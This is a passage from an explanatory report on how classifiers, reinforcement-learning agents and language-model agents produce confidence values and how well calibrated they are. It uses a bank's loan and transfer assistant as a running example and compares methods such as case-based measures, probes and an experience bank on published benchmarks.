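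*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) objects that this result is misleading about deep networks on complex inputs. Scaling up an image of a handwritten digit only makes its pixels more intense, and it isn't obvious that the scaled image should count as unfamiliar. The paper argues that a deep network filters its input for features that matter to the task, and that its confidence depends on how strongly those features appear and how familiar their combination is. A strange image may contain few of them and so get low confidence. I think both papers can be right, since the 2018 result proves that high confidence far from the training data is possible, while the 2021 argument concerns how often it happens with realistic inputs.

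### Votes in a forest and disagreement in an ensemble

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions into final groups called leaves. A random forest combines many trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) describes two ways to get an answer's probability from a forest. In the first, each tree votes for one answer, and the probability is the share of trees that voted for the answer in question. In the second, each tree finds the leaf that the new case falls into and gives the share of training cases there that had that answer, and the forest averages these shares.

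The two results can differ widely. Suppose each of 100 trees puts an applicant in a leaf where 60% of past applicants repaid. All 100 trees vote for repayment, so the vote share is 1, while the average is 0.6. The vote share measures how much the trees agree, and they can all agree on a prediction that is only slightly better than chance. *From Uncertainty to Precision* therefore expects averaging to be better calibrated. The evidence is mixed, though. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, cite a 2008 comparison by Boström in which voting trees were better calibrated, as measured by the Brier score.

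The two methods give the same result if the trees keep splitting until every leaf contains a single answer. A leaf then gives a probability of 1 even if it holds only three past applicants, all of whom repaid. Shaker and Hüllermeier give a small example in which the average probability error, measured by the Brier score, is known. They add the score over both answers, which doubles it. A tree with one split has an expected score of 0.38, of which miscalibration contributes 0.005. Splitting until the leaves are pure raises the score to 0.75 and the contribution of miscalibration to 0.29. Making no split removes the miscalibration, but the score is still 0.50 because every case gets the same probability.

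Averaging over many trees and limiting their depth both reduce these extremes. On 30 real datasets, Shaker and Hüllermeier found that no correction method consistently improved a forest's calibration, and that a forest with well-chosen settings often matched or beat the best of them. But good settings don't help with unfamiliar inputs. An applicant who earns $10 million falls into the same leaves as everyone else above the highest income threshold, and the trees may all make the same prediction for someone unlike any case they were trained on.

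Builders can also average the predictions of several neural networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of missing knowledge. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit* similarly averages the softmax probabilities over many plausible settings of one network's weights. But networks trained on the same records can share gaps. If those records include no farmers' accounts, the networks may all make the same mistake about a farmer with high confidence.

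The builder should calibrate the average rather than each member before averaging. Shaker and Hüllermeier report that, in two 2021 studies, calibrating the members first made the final calibration worse, sometimes worse than with no correction. Averaging members that disagree pulls the result toward the middle, so even calibrated members can produce an underconfident average.

### Why a policy's numbers are not chances of being right

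A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. Its policy may give a probability for each action. Many agents also compute a Q-value, which is an estimate of the total future reward after an action, with later rewards counting for less. Both numbers often lie between 0 and 1, so they are easy to mistake for confidence values.

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot to cross six rooms to a table. It received a reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for leaving the building, and each further step of delay reduced a reward's value by 10%. After training, all three actions in the first room had similar Q-values. The robot chose actions by applying softmax to the Q-values, so it would pick each one about 33% of the time, although each had about a 90% chance of eventual success.

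The action probability also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the agent favors the best action. For the same estimated Q-values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the first action has a probability of 47% at the temperature Cruz and colleagues used (0.25) and 87% at a temperature of 0.05.

A Q-value combines the chance of success with the size of the rewards and the delay before them. Doubling every reward doubles the Q-value but leaves the chance of success unchanged. If success gives an immediate reward of 1 and failure gives −1, an action that succeeds 80% of the time has a Q-value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

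Cruz and colleagues tried to convert Q-values into chances of success. With no randomness in the robot's movements, their formula is

$$\hat{P} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q}{R},$$

where R is the reward for finishing, and results outside the range from 0 to 1 are cut off at its ends. In a demonstration, the robot explained a move either by its Q-value of 0.744 or by a "95.8% probability of reaching the table". (The printed formula actually gives 93.6%.) Cruz and colleagues chose the ½ and the 1 to move the curve into a plausible range, and the formula really measures distance from the reward. If a robot is certain to succeed but the delay discounts its reward 20 times, the formula gives it a 54% chance. *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (2022) adds that values from such a conversion don't settle until the Q-values do.

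A safer method is to count how often each action was part of a successful attempt, which Cruz and colleagues also did. After 50 attempts, the rates in the first room were 48% for going left, 70% for going right and 64% for staying. The converted Q-values typically differed from the counted rates by 8 to 10 percentage points during training. The counts have a weakness too, because they include early attempts, when the robot had barely learned the task. Even an accurate estimate of an action's chance of success doesn't give the probability that it was the right choice, since another action might have been more likely to succeed.

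### The Interpretable Confidence Measure

A loan officer who asks where a softmax value of 0.8 came from won't get a useful answer. Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, propose a value that the officer can trace to particular past cases. Their Interpretable Confidence Measure works with any model, because it needs only the input, the model's advice and a memory of cases whose correct answers are known. It has four steps:

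1. **Update the memory.** Add each new case once its correct answer is known, and drop the oldest.
2. **Select similar cases.** Find the k cases in memory that are most similar to the current one.
3. **Separate them.** Put the cases whose correct answer matches the current advice in one group, $S^+$, and the rest in another, $S^-$.
4. **Compute the value.** Subtract the weight of the second group from that of the first, and divide by the total weight.

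As a formula, with $w(x, x_i)$ for the weight of past case $x_i$ when the current case is $x$:

$$C(x) = \frac{\sum_{x_i \in S^+} w(x, x_i) - \sum_{x_i \in S^-} w(x, x_i)}{\sum_{x_i \in S} w(x, x_i)}$$

In the simplest version, every selected case has a weight of 1. Suppose the bank's model predicts repayment, and 8 of the 10 most similar past applicants repaid. Then C = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Because C runs from −1 (all the evidence is against the advice) to 1 (all of it is in favor), the share of supporting cases is (C + 1)/2 = 0.8. This share, rather than C, is the number to compare with a success rate. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest showing users an explanation that includes C itself, so the officer would read that the system is "0.6 confident" when 80% of similar applicants repaid.

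Supporting cases are those where the current advice would have been correct, whether or not the model got them right. If the model had wrongly predicted default for all eight applicants who repaid, C would still be 0.6. In effect, C measures whether a second, very simple classifier agrees with the first. In *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues instead use the model's accuracy on the most similar cases. In this example, that accuracy would be between 0 and 0.2, so the officer could see that the model does badly on such applicants.

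### Choosing the neighbors

Ten cases are too few to estimate a percentage precisely. If 8 out of 10 repaid, the true rate among such applicants could plausibly be anywhere between about 49% and 94%. A larger k reduces this uncertainty but brings in less similar people. If k is close to the size of the memory, the value just reflects how common each answer is overall. With k = 2, the simplest version can only give −1, 0 or 1, and van der Waa and colleagues saw it jump between similar inputs. A k of 10 worked best on both of their benchmark datasets.

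Giving closer cases more weight makes the value change more smoothly. In an earlier version of the measure, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *ICM*, use the weight $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where d is the distance to the past case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. They also report the supporting share directly, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the eight applicants who repaid are at a distance of 1.2 and the two who defaulted are much closer, at 0.2:

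| Weighting | Supporting share |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.80 |
| σ = 1 | 0.67 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.20 |

The same ten people can therefore count as strong evidence for or against the loan. The 2020 paper makes the choice of σ less arbitrary by calculating it from the distances, and the version that uses the average distance to the neighbors was the least sensitive to k.

The distance function matters even more, because it decides who counts as similar. Take an applicant with an income of $50,000 and two years at their address. One past applicant earned $50,100 and had lived at their address for 20 years, and another earned $51,000 and had lived at theirs for two. The first is about ten times closer if the program measures income in dollars, but the second is 18 times closer if it measures income in thousands of dollars. According to the 2018 paper, the measure will not work well if the distance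 function doesn't fit the structure of the data. A neural network can learn a better distance function, which may be necessary for images, but then the officer can no longer see why the program chose those ten people.

The measure also has trouble with unfamiliar inputs. It always uses the ten nearest cases, even if all of them are far away, and dividing by the total weight removes the information about how far away they are. A builder should show the typical distance to these cases next to the confidence value.

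The choice of which cases to keep in the memory also matters. The 2018 version gives priority to cases whose correct answer is rare in the memory. If 90 of 100 similar applicants repaid but the memory keeps ten who repaid and ten who defaulted, the share who repaid falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The 2020 version avoids this distortion by keeping a simple queue of recent cases. The queue also lets the measure adapt. When van der Waa and colleagues abruptly changed the data in a simulation, the measure recovered nearly as well as a forest that they retrained after every case. For loans, though, the bank may wait years for the correct answers.

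### What the accuracy tests measured

Van der Waa and colleagues tested the measure on two benchmark tasks, diagnosing heart disease and recognizing handwritten digits, each with a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network. They report that it was as accurate as the models' own confidence values, which came from Platt scaling (a fitted correction) for the support vector machine, votes for the random forest and softmax for the neural network. They also report 87% accuracy for a network that predicts when a ship will drift off position.

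Accuracy here doesn't show whether C is calibrated, because it depends only on the sign of C. The measure scores a point if C is zero or positive and the advice is right, or if C is negative and the advice is wrong. A C of 0.02 on correct advice therefore scores the same as a C of 0.98. If the advice were right every time C was 0.1, accuracy in those cases would be perfect, even though the supporting share of 0.55 would be far below the actual success rate of 100%.

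It is also easy to score well on this test. A confidence value that is always positive scores exactly the model's accuracy, which was 74–78% on the heart data and 97–99% on the digits. The models' own confidence values could not be negative, so van der Waa and colleagues counted a value of zero as correct for wrong advice. But the probability of the most likely answer is never zero, so these values also score exactly the model's accuracy. A method that only matches them does no better on this test than a program that always expects the advice to be right.

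The ship result may be worse than that, because the 2018 paper describes a ship-drift network that was 96.59% accurate on simulated voyages. If the 87% comes from this network, as seems likely, predicting that the network is always right would have scored about 97%. The paper also shows the measure beating a method that estimates the chance of being right from the gap between the model's two highest probabilities, but that comparison uses the same sign-based test. These results don't rule out good calibration, but checking it would require a score such as the ECE of the supporting share.

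### What ship operators and survey participants preferred

The case for the measure depends more on how easily people understand it. In *The design and validation of an intuitive confidence measure* (2018), van der Waa, van Diggelen and Neerincx interviewed five ship operators about three kinds of confidence value: the case-based measure, softmax, and a second model trained to predict the first model's errors. The operators thought they understood all three, but the interviewer and a machine-learning expert disagreed and rated the operators' understanding of the case-based measure highest.

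The operators understood this method but did not prefer it. According to the 2020 paper, they preferred softmax because they found confidence hard to estimate in their own work and expected a good method to be complex. The 2018 paper instead reports that three of the five leaned toward the second model, which most of them had misunderstood as a mixture of the other two methods. Both accounts suggest that some operators distrusted the method they could follow because it looked too simple. Two of the five saw no use for a confidence value because they thought a system should show only predictions that are always correct.

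Van der Waa and colleagues also surveyed 40 people online about a self-driving car that advises its driver to switch on automatic mode. Participants rated past experience with the car's advice as more important than understanding how the car computes its confidence. When asked to rank five kinds of explanation, they ranked a general summary of past experience above a summary that added a specific case where the advice had been wrong, a forecast of road conditions, and no explanation. They did not rank it significantly above a description of the current situation.

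This supports explaining confidence through past cases, but participants judged written descriptions and never used the confidence value to make a decision. Their lack of interest in the failure is also a reason for caution. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect confirmation bias and recommend showing contradictory cases anyway. For the bank's applicant, the officer would see the two people who defaulted as well as the eight who repaid.

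## Confidence in a language-model agent's next action

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers as the classifiers in the previous section did. It becomes an agent when other software executes some of that text. If a customer asks a bank's assistant to move $200 from checking to savings, the model writes a tool call, such as `transfer(from="checking", to="savings", amount=200)`, and the bank's software moves the money. The bank needs the confidence value before the software runs the call, since a mistaken transfer may be hard to reverse.

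Builders can take the value from several signals, which differ in cost and in the access they need:

| Signal | Extra model calls per action | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | Token probabilities |
| Verbalized confidence | None, or one if asked separately | Text only |
| Agreement among n samples | n − 1 | Text only |
| Entropy over meanings | n − 1, plus comparisons of the samples | Text only in the simplest version |
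| Probe | None | The model's internal activations, plus labelled examples |
| Experience bank | One, plus labelling after each task | Text only |

*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared most of these signals on four benchmarks: recorded web pages (Mind2Web), live websites (Mind2Web-Live), phone apps (AMEX) and shell commands (InterCode-Bash). An action counted as right if it matched a human annotator's choice or made measurable progress. Agents running on GPT-5.4 were right on 19% of their actions in Mind2Web, 30% in Mind2Web-Live, 69% in AMEX and about 41% in InterCode-Bash.

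### Token probabilities

Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The simplest confidence value is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. If four tokens in the transfer call have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 and the rest have a probability of 1, the product is about 0.36.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as calls get longer, so many researchers use the geometric mean, which is 1 divided by perplexity. The mean is 0.78 over the four uncertain tokens, but it rises to 0.95 over a 20-token call that also includes 16 certain tokens of punctuation and formatting. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) left out formatting tokens because including them made the estimate noisier and less accurate.

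Both versions measure the probability of one particular wording. If the model is equally likely to write `amount=200` and `amount=200.00`, neither call can have a probability above 0.5, even though both move the same $200. A high probability also doesn't prove that an action is good, since the model may be very likely to repeat a mistake.

Subramani and colleagues measured the calibration of the product on tool calls by three small Llama models and found a smoothed ECE between 0.184 and 0.312. Discrimination varies more. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, found that perplexity separated right from wrong tool calls with an average AUROC of 0.62 in models of about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 in models of 70 billion.

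On Mind2Web, which covers web pages, Zeng and colleagues found that wrong actions tended to have higher token probabilities than right ones (AUROC 0.34 to 0.37). When they set aside the half of GPT-5.4's actions with the lowest probabilities, accuracy fell from 19.4% on all actions to 12.4% on the rest. The same formula was useful on AMEX, which covers phone apps, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75.

An agent's builder also depends on the model provider to return token probabilities. Zeng and colleagues requested them on every GPT-5.4 call on Mind2Web-Live, but the interface returned none for 1,289 of the 2,819 calls. They filled in 0.5 for the missing values, so their token-probability results in that setting are partly an artifact of that substitution.

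### Asking the model

Verbalized confidence works with any model, because the builder only asks the model to write a confidence value next to the action. In a variant called P(True), the builder asks the model in a separate call whether the proposed action is correct. The confidence value is the probability of the token "True", so this variant requires access to token probabilities.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but less so after training on human preferences. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a later explanation by Xie and colleagues that imitating example texts tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training for reward encourages overconfidence.

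A model's stated confidence in its next action can be nearly useless. On Mind2Web, GPT-5.4's verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.50, meaning it was far too high and no better than chance at distinguishing right actions from wrong ones. It did much better on AMEX, with an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.76. Asking the model to reason before stating a value improved the Mind2Web results only slightly, to an ECE of 0.46 and an AUROC of 0.60.

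An agent's calibration also depends on the type of tool it uses. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search makes agents systematically overconfident, while their confidence matches their accuracy better when they run code. The paper attributes this difference to the feedback agents receive, because search results are noisy, while a program either runs or returns an error.

### How well current models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

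Several studies from the second half of 2026 measured models' confidence in single answers. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models judged whether portraits were real. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values from charts and work as agents to answer finance questions from folders of documents. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) used multiple-choice medical questions.

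In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) set the hardest test. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed 13 unsuitable problems, and the model settled nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs.

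| Task | Model | Average stated confidence minus accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-made portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 |
| Detecting AI-made portraits | Claude Fable 5 | −5.7 |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.8 |
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | −7.8 |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.5 |
| Answering from document folders | GPT-5.6 Sol | about +16 |
| Medical questions | GPT-6 Sol | +8.4 to +16.0 |
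| Forecasting its own success on open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | +51.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence hardly changed between the charts and the document folders. It stated about 98% on both, and was right 97% of the time on charts and about 82% on the folders. Someone who had tested it only on charts would have thought it almost perfectly calibrated. (Sánchez works at a small company, and some of the study's conclusions depend on the program that graded the answers.)

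*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found that calibration depends heavily on the task. Two GPT-6 models were clearly overconfident when judging whether texts contained hallucinations (fluent but false or unsupported statements). One of them, GPT-6 Luna, was right less than half the time on one type of error at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95. Among the other models in the study, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while the choice of model explained 15%.

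Poorly calibrated confidence values can still rank outputs by how likely they are to be correct. On the open conjectures, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's AUROC was 0.71. It settled three of the eight problems to which it gave probabilities in the 80s, and two of the 42 to which it gave probabilities in the 50s. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, however, five of six frontier models stated confidence on an authorship question that was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a reader could learn more from a stated confidence value about which model had answered than about whether the answer was right.

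A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has no sources to consult, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Such a change alters the mix of answers that receive a confidence value, so a builder should measure calibration again after switching models.

### Agreement among repeated samples

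A builder who has access only to the model's text can run the same request several times and count how often the results agree. If four of five samples contain the same tool call, that call's confidence value is 0.8. Taking five samples requires four extra model calls before every action.

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, sampled each tool call three times and compared the function names and arguments. Disagreement among the samples revealed 79% of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong calls, with no false alarms, but only 45% of Qwen-7B's. When a model makes the same mistake every time, the samples agree, so taking more of them doesn't help.

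Zeng and colleagues tested a related method, a formula that computes confidence from the probabilities of five sampled outputs. On Mind2Web with GPT-5.4, its ECE was 0.205, compared with 0.500 for verbalized confidence. But on all four benchmarks its ECE was almost equal to the share of right actions (on AMEX, for example, the ECE was 0.694 and the share was 0.687), as it would be if the formula gave nearly every action a confidence close to zero. Its ECE was low on Mind2Web mainly because most actions there were wrong.

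Exact agreement is too strict for sentences, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Lin and colleagues trace to papers by Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024), groups the samples by meaning first. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. The entropy is then

$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \log_2 p(c),$$

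where p(c) is the share of samples in group c, or their share of the total probability if the builder has token probabilities. If every sample has the same meaning, H is 0. Comparing five samples in both directions takes up to 20 checks. The result measures spread, so a builder who wants a confidence value should use the share of samples in the chosen answer's group.

### Deciding which tool calls count as the same action

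Grouping by meaning is much harder for tool calls. Suppose the bank's agent produces these five samples for the request to move $200 from checking to savings today:

1. `transfer(from="checking", to="savings", amount=200)`
2. `transfer(to="savings", amount=200.00, from="checking")`
3. `move_funds(source="checking", target="savings", cents=20000)`
4. `transfer(from="savings", to="checking", amount=200)`
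5. `schedule_transfer(from="checking", to="savings", amount=200, date="tomorrow")`

No two calls have identical text, so exact agreement gives the first call a confidence of 0.2, and the entropy is 2.32 bits. The first three calls all move $200 from checking to savings now, so if the builder groups calls by effect, the first call's confidence rises to 0.6 and the entropy falls to 1.37 bits. A measure of text similarity would get the groups wrong, because call 4 contains exactly the same words as call 1 but moves the money in the opposite direction, and call 3 makes the same transfer as call 1 but looks quite different.

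A reader can usually tell whether two sentences mean the same thing, but whether two tool calls have the same effect may depend on facts that aren't in the text. If `move_funds` charges a fee, call 3 has a different effect from the first two. If the bank has already closed its books for the day, a transfer requested now may go through tomorrow, and then call 5 has the same effect as call 1. The agent can't run all five calls to compare their effects, because that would move the money several times.

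A builder can handle simple cases by sorting the arguments and converting the units. If a copy of the system exists, the agent can run each call there and compare the results. Such checks against the real environment would also catch other mistakes. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents and found that 43.9% contained at least one hallucinated tool call, which is a call based on a false assumption about the environment. The rate was 46.6% in failed runs and 32.3% in successful ones.

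Two actions with different effects can also both be right. The agent might check the balance before making the transfer, but a sample that starts with this check would count as disagreement. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) concludes that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined in long tasks because many paths can lead to success, and uses the success of the whole task as the event to predict.

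The problem affects the labels used to test confidence values. Subramani and colleagues counted a tool call as right only if it exactly matched the reference. If call 1 were the reference, calls 2 and 3 would count as wrong, and a value calibrated on such labels would underestimate the chance that the agent did what the customer wanted. Healy and colleagues first put the arguments into a standard form, so call 2 would probably count as right, but call 3 would still count as wrong because it uses a different function.

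### How probes work

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the model's output will be right. The builder trains it in four steps:

1. Run the model on questions or tasks with known answers.
2. Save the activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the question or the last token of a tool call.
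3. Label each output right or wrong.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations, while leaving the model itself unchanged.

The usual classifier is logistic regression, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where h is the list of activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Once trained, the probe adds almost no cost. But it requires access to the activations, which rules out most commercial models unless the provider offers a probe.

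Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler method on six open models. They recorded each model's activations after it processed a question but before it began to answer. They subtracted the average activations for questions the model got wrong from the average for questions it got right, and scored each new question by its position along the resulting direction. This score isn't a probability, so they tested only discrimination.

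On trivia questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, against 0.50 to 0.64 for verbalized confidence. When a model wrote "I don't know", its activations were usually at the low end of the direction. As few as 160 examples were enough to train a robust probe, and training on 2,560 matched the results of training on the full set of about 48,500.

Some of this signal is question difficulty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a predictor that used only the question's text, not the model's activations. It beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models. The probe did better on new kinds of question, such as which country a city is in, where it scored 0.73 to 0.88 and the text-only predictor scored 0.66 to 0.71. Neither did much better than chance on math word problems.

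### Whether probes transfer to new tasks

Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, measured how much worse probes perform on new data. They collected one model's answers (Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters) to nine sets of medical questions and five sets of reading-comprehension questions. On medical questions, the average AUROC fell from 0.624 on the set a probe was trained on to 0.558 on the other medical sets. For reading comprehension, it fell from 0.759 to 0.709. Probes trained on one kind of task and tested on the other scored about 0.50, no better than guessing.

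Training the probe on several question sets together helped, especially when it used only 250 of the 2,560 activations. On a medical question set not used in training, the average AUROC rose from 0.627 with all the activations to 0.689 with the best selection. But 250 activations chosen at random gave 0.677, so most of the improvement came from making the probe smaller, which makes it less able to overfit its training data.

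Such peculiarities can be as simple as answer length. If a model's wrong answers are usually longer than its right ones, a probe can score well by detecting length, but it will fail on questions where length and correctness are unrelated. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove these shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. Long answers appeared equally often with accurate and inaccurate words, so length alone could not predict whether the word was accurate.

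These probes were trained on trivia questions for three small models and tested on two other question sets. Their AUROCs were 0.68 to 0.74 on one set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other. They beat ordinary probes in five of the six comparisons, but the ordinary probes did better on the trivia questions for two of the three models. The two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

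How well a probe transfers to new question sets also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over a simple baseline on new question sets, while probes for Gemma and Qwen models lost all of theirs.

Long reasoning also makes it harder for a probe that uses only the question to predict success, because the model may find or lose the right answer as it reasons. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B when the model reasoned at length. A more flexible probe reached 0.76, so some of the information was present in a form that a linear probe could not use.

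### Probes on tool calls

Researchers have mostly tested probes on factual questions. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* reports the widest test on actions. Yeats and colleagues gave 18 open models 750 requests each, such as answering a question with a particular function, and trained probes on the activations at the last token of each tool call. They excluded models that made too many errors. For most of the rest, the probes' AUROC was above 0.80 across most layers. It was about 0.06 higher in the largest models than in those with about 8 billion parameters.

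These probes can catch errors that ordinary software would miss. A program can reject a tool call with a missing bracket or with text in place of a number, but not a transfer of $2,000 that should have been $200, because both amounts are valid. Yeats and colleagues trained probes on some types of error, such as wrong values and missing arguments, and tested them on types they hadn't seen, such as invented functions. Many still had an AUROC above 0.75. Probes for wrong values transferred less well to a different collection of tool calls, where AUROC peaked at 0.70 to 0.75.

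An AUROC above 0.80 can still mean many false alarms. To catch 90% of the wrong calls, the probes had to flag about 34% of the right ones in the largest models and 50–60% in the smaller ones. If one of the largest models makes 1,000 calls and 100 are wrong, the probe flags 90 of the wrong calls and about 306 of the right ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged calls are wrong.

The scores are also less certain than the number of models suggests, because each AUROC depends on only about 20 to 37 errors. Each probe's test set contained 225 calls, and the models were wrong on roughly 9–16% of them. The requests were short, clear and independent of each other, unlike the later steps of a long task. Yeats and colleagues did not measure calibration.

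Healy and colleagues trained similar probes on the last layer of three models and compared them with agreement among three samples. The probes correctly classified 86%, 73% and 74% of the calls, while agreement correctly classified 94–95%. Judging from the agreement figures, about three quarters of the calls were right for two of the models and about nine tenths for Qwen-7B. If the probes faced the same calls, then accepting every call would have been more accurate than using the probes for two of the three models. However, the probes need no extra samples.

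Subramani and colleagues tested the calibration of MICE, a method that decodes text from each layer of the model as if that layer were the last. The text from early layers is gibberish, and the text from later layers gradually approaches the final tool call. MICE measures how similar each layer's text is to that call, then trains a classifier on these similarities and the call's token probability. A call that takes shape gradually may be more reliable than one that changes in the last few layers.

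MICE had a calibration error of 0.025–0.050, compared with 0.184–0.312 for the raw token probability. A much simpler correction of the token probability alone did about as well, at 0.027–0.039, so good calibration didn't require information from the layers. That information helped mainly in deciding which calls to run. When the penalty for a wrong call equaled the reward for a right one, the best version of MICE gained 0.07 to 0.10 per call, while the simple correction gained at most 0.03. On tools absent from its training data, MICE stayed fairly well calibrated (0.032–0.065) but lost much of its advantage in deciding which calls to run.

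*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes work by Tatsat and Shater that uses probes to predict other things about an action. One probe predicts whether the agent needs a tool at all, and another estimates how serious the consequences of the tool call would be. A bank might well want the estimate of severity next to the confidence value, because a 10% chance of error matters more for a transfer than for a balance check.

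### The Critic Experience Bank

All the signals so far concern the current action. Zeng and colleagues add a record of what happened after similar actions in the past. In their method, a language model called the critic estimates the chance that a proposed action will advance the task:

1. **Retrieve.** Find the two most similar past actions that helped and the two most similar that did not, by comparing the words used for the task, the situation and the action.
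2. **Score.** Give the critic these four cases, the current task, the steps so far and a warning if the agent is repeating itself. The critic returns a value between 0 and 1, and only then does the agent act.
3. **Review.** When the task is over, have a language model label every step as productive or unproductive, taking the majority of five attempts.
4. **Store.** Save each action with its situation, its result, its label and the critic's original score.

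Each case includes the critic's earlier score, so the critic can use its own past mistakes. For example, if it gave 0.9 to clicking a "Continue" button and the click achieved nothing, its instructions include that record the next time it sees a similar page. The bank of cases starts empty, and neither the critic nor the agent needs training. The method resembles the Interpretable Confidence Measure, which also uses similar past cases but weighs them with a fixed formula instead of a language model.

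With GPT-5.4 as both agent and critic, the results were as follows. Each cell gives the ECE and then the AUROC:

| Method | Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live | AMEX | InterCode-Bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.71, 0.34 | 0.44, 0.37 | 0.23, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.60 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.53, 0.48 | 0.22, 0.76 | 0.34, 0.59 |
| P(True) | 0.40, 0.62 | 0.42, 0.61 | 0.23, 0.69 | 0.40, 0.57 |
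| Reasoning, then a stated value | 0.46, 0.60 | 0.41, 0.61 | 0.20, 0.77 | 0.34, 0.52 |
| Experience bank | 0.18, 0.70 | 0.17, 0.76 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.25, 0.64 |

Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Next. The bank had the best or joint-best ECE, Brier score and AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and its ECE was up to 54% lower than that of the best alternative.

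On Mind2Web, removing the bank raised the ECE from 0.176 to 0.318. Using only productive examples raised it to 0.241, and choosing examples at random raised it to 0.218. Replacing the labels that the language model assigned after each task with the benchmark's own labels lowered the ECE only slightly on Mind2Web, to 0.169, but more on AMEX, from 0.183 to 0.154.

The method requires one critic call per action, with about 2,060 input tokens on Mind2Web, and five labelling passes after each task. The agent can then focus on the actions most likely to be wrong. In one test, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reconsider the quarter of its actions with the lowest confidence values. Accuracy rose from 18.3% to 23.4%, close to the 23.6% reached when they selected actions knowing which were wrong.

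How actions are labeled as correct or incorrect affects these results considerably. When Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge the actions and accept reasonable alternatives to the annotator's choice, the share of correct actions on Mind2Web rose from 19% to 32%. The bank's confidence values did not change, but their ECE fell from 0.176 to 0.076 and their AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.84. Much of the apparent miscalibration therefore came from counting only the annotator's choice as correct.

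The bank's advantage is in ranking, and its values are still poor as probabilities under the strict labels. An agent that gave every action on Mind2Web a confidence of 0.194, its average accuracy, would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.156, compared with the bank's 0.206. A constant value matches or beats the bank's Brier score in at least ten of the twelve combinations, although the builder would have to know the average accuracy in advance to set it. One possible cause of the poor probabilities is that the critic always receives equal numbers of productive and unproductive examples, even when four actions out of five are wrong.

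## Confidence that a multi-step task will succeed

When a customer asks the bank's assistant to close an account, the assistant has to find the account, cancel its standing payments, move the remaining money and then close the account. A mistake in any of these steps can spoil the result, so the customer needs a confidence value for the whole task. Multiplying the confidence values of the individual steps can give a badly wrong value for the task, even if each step's value is perfectly calibrated.

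### Why multiplying step values fails

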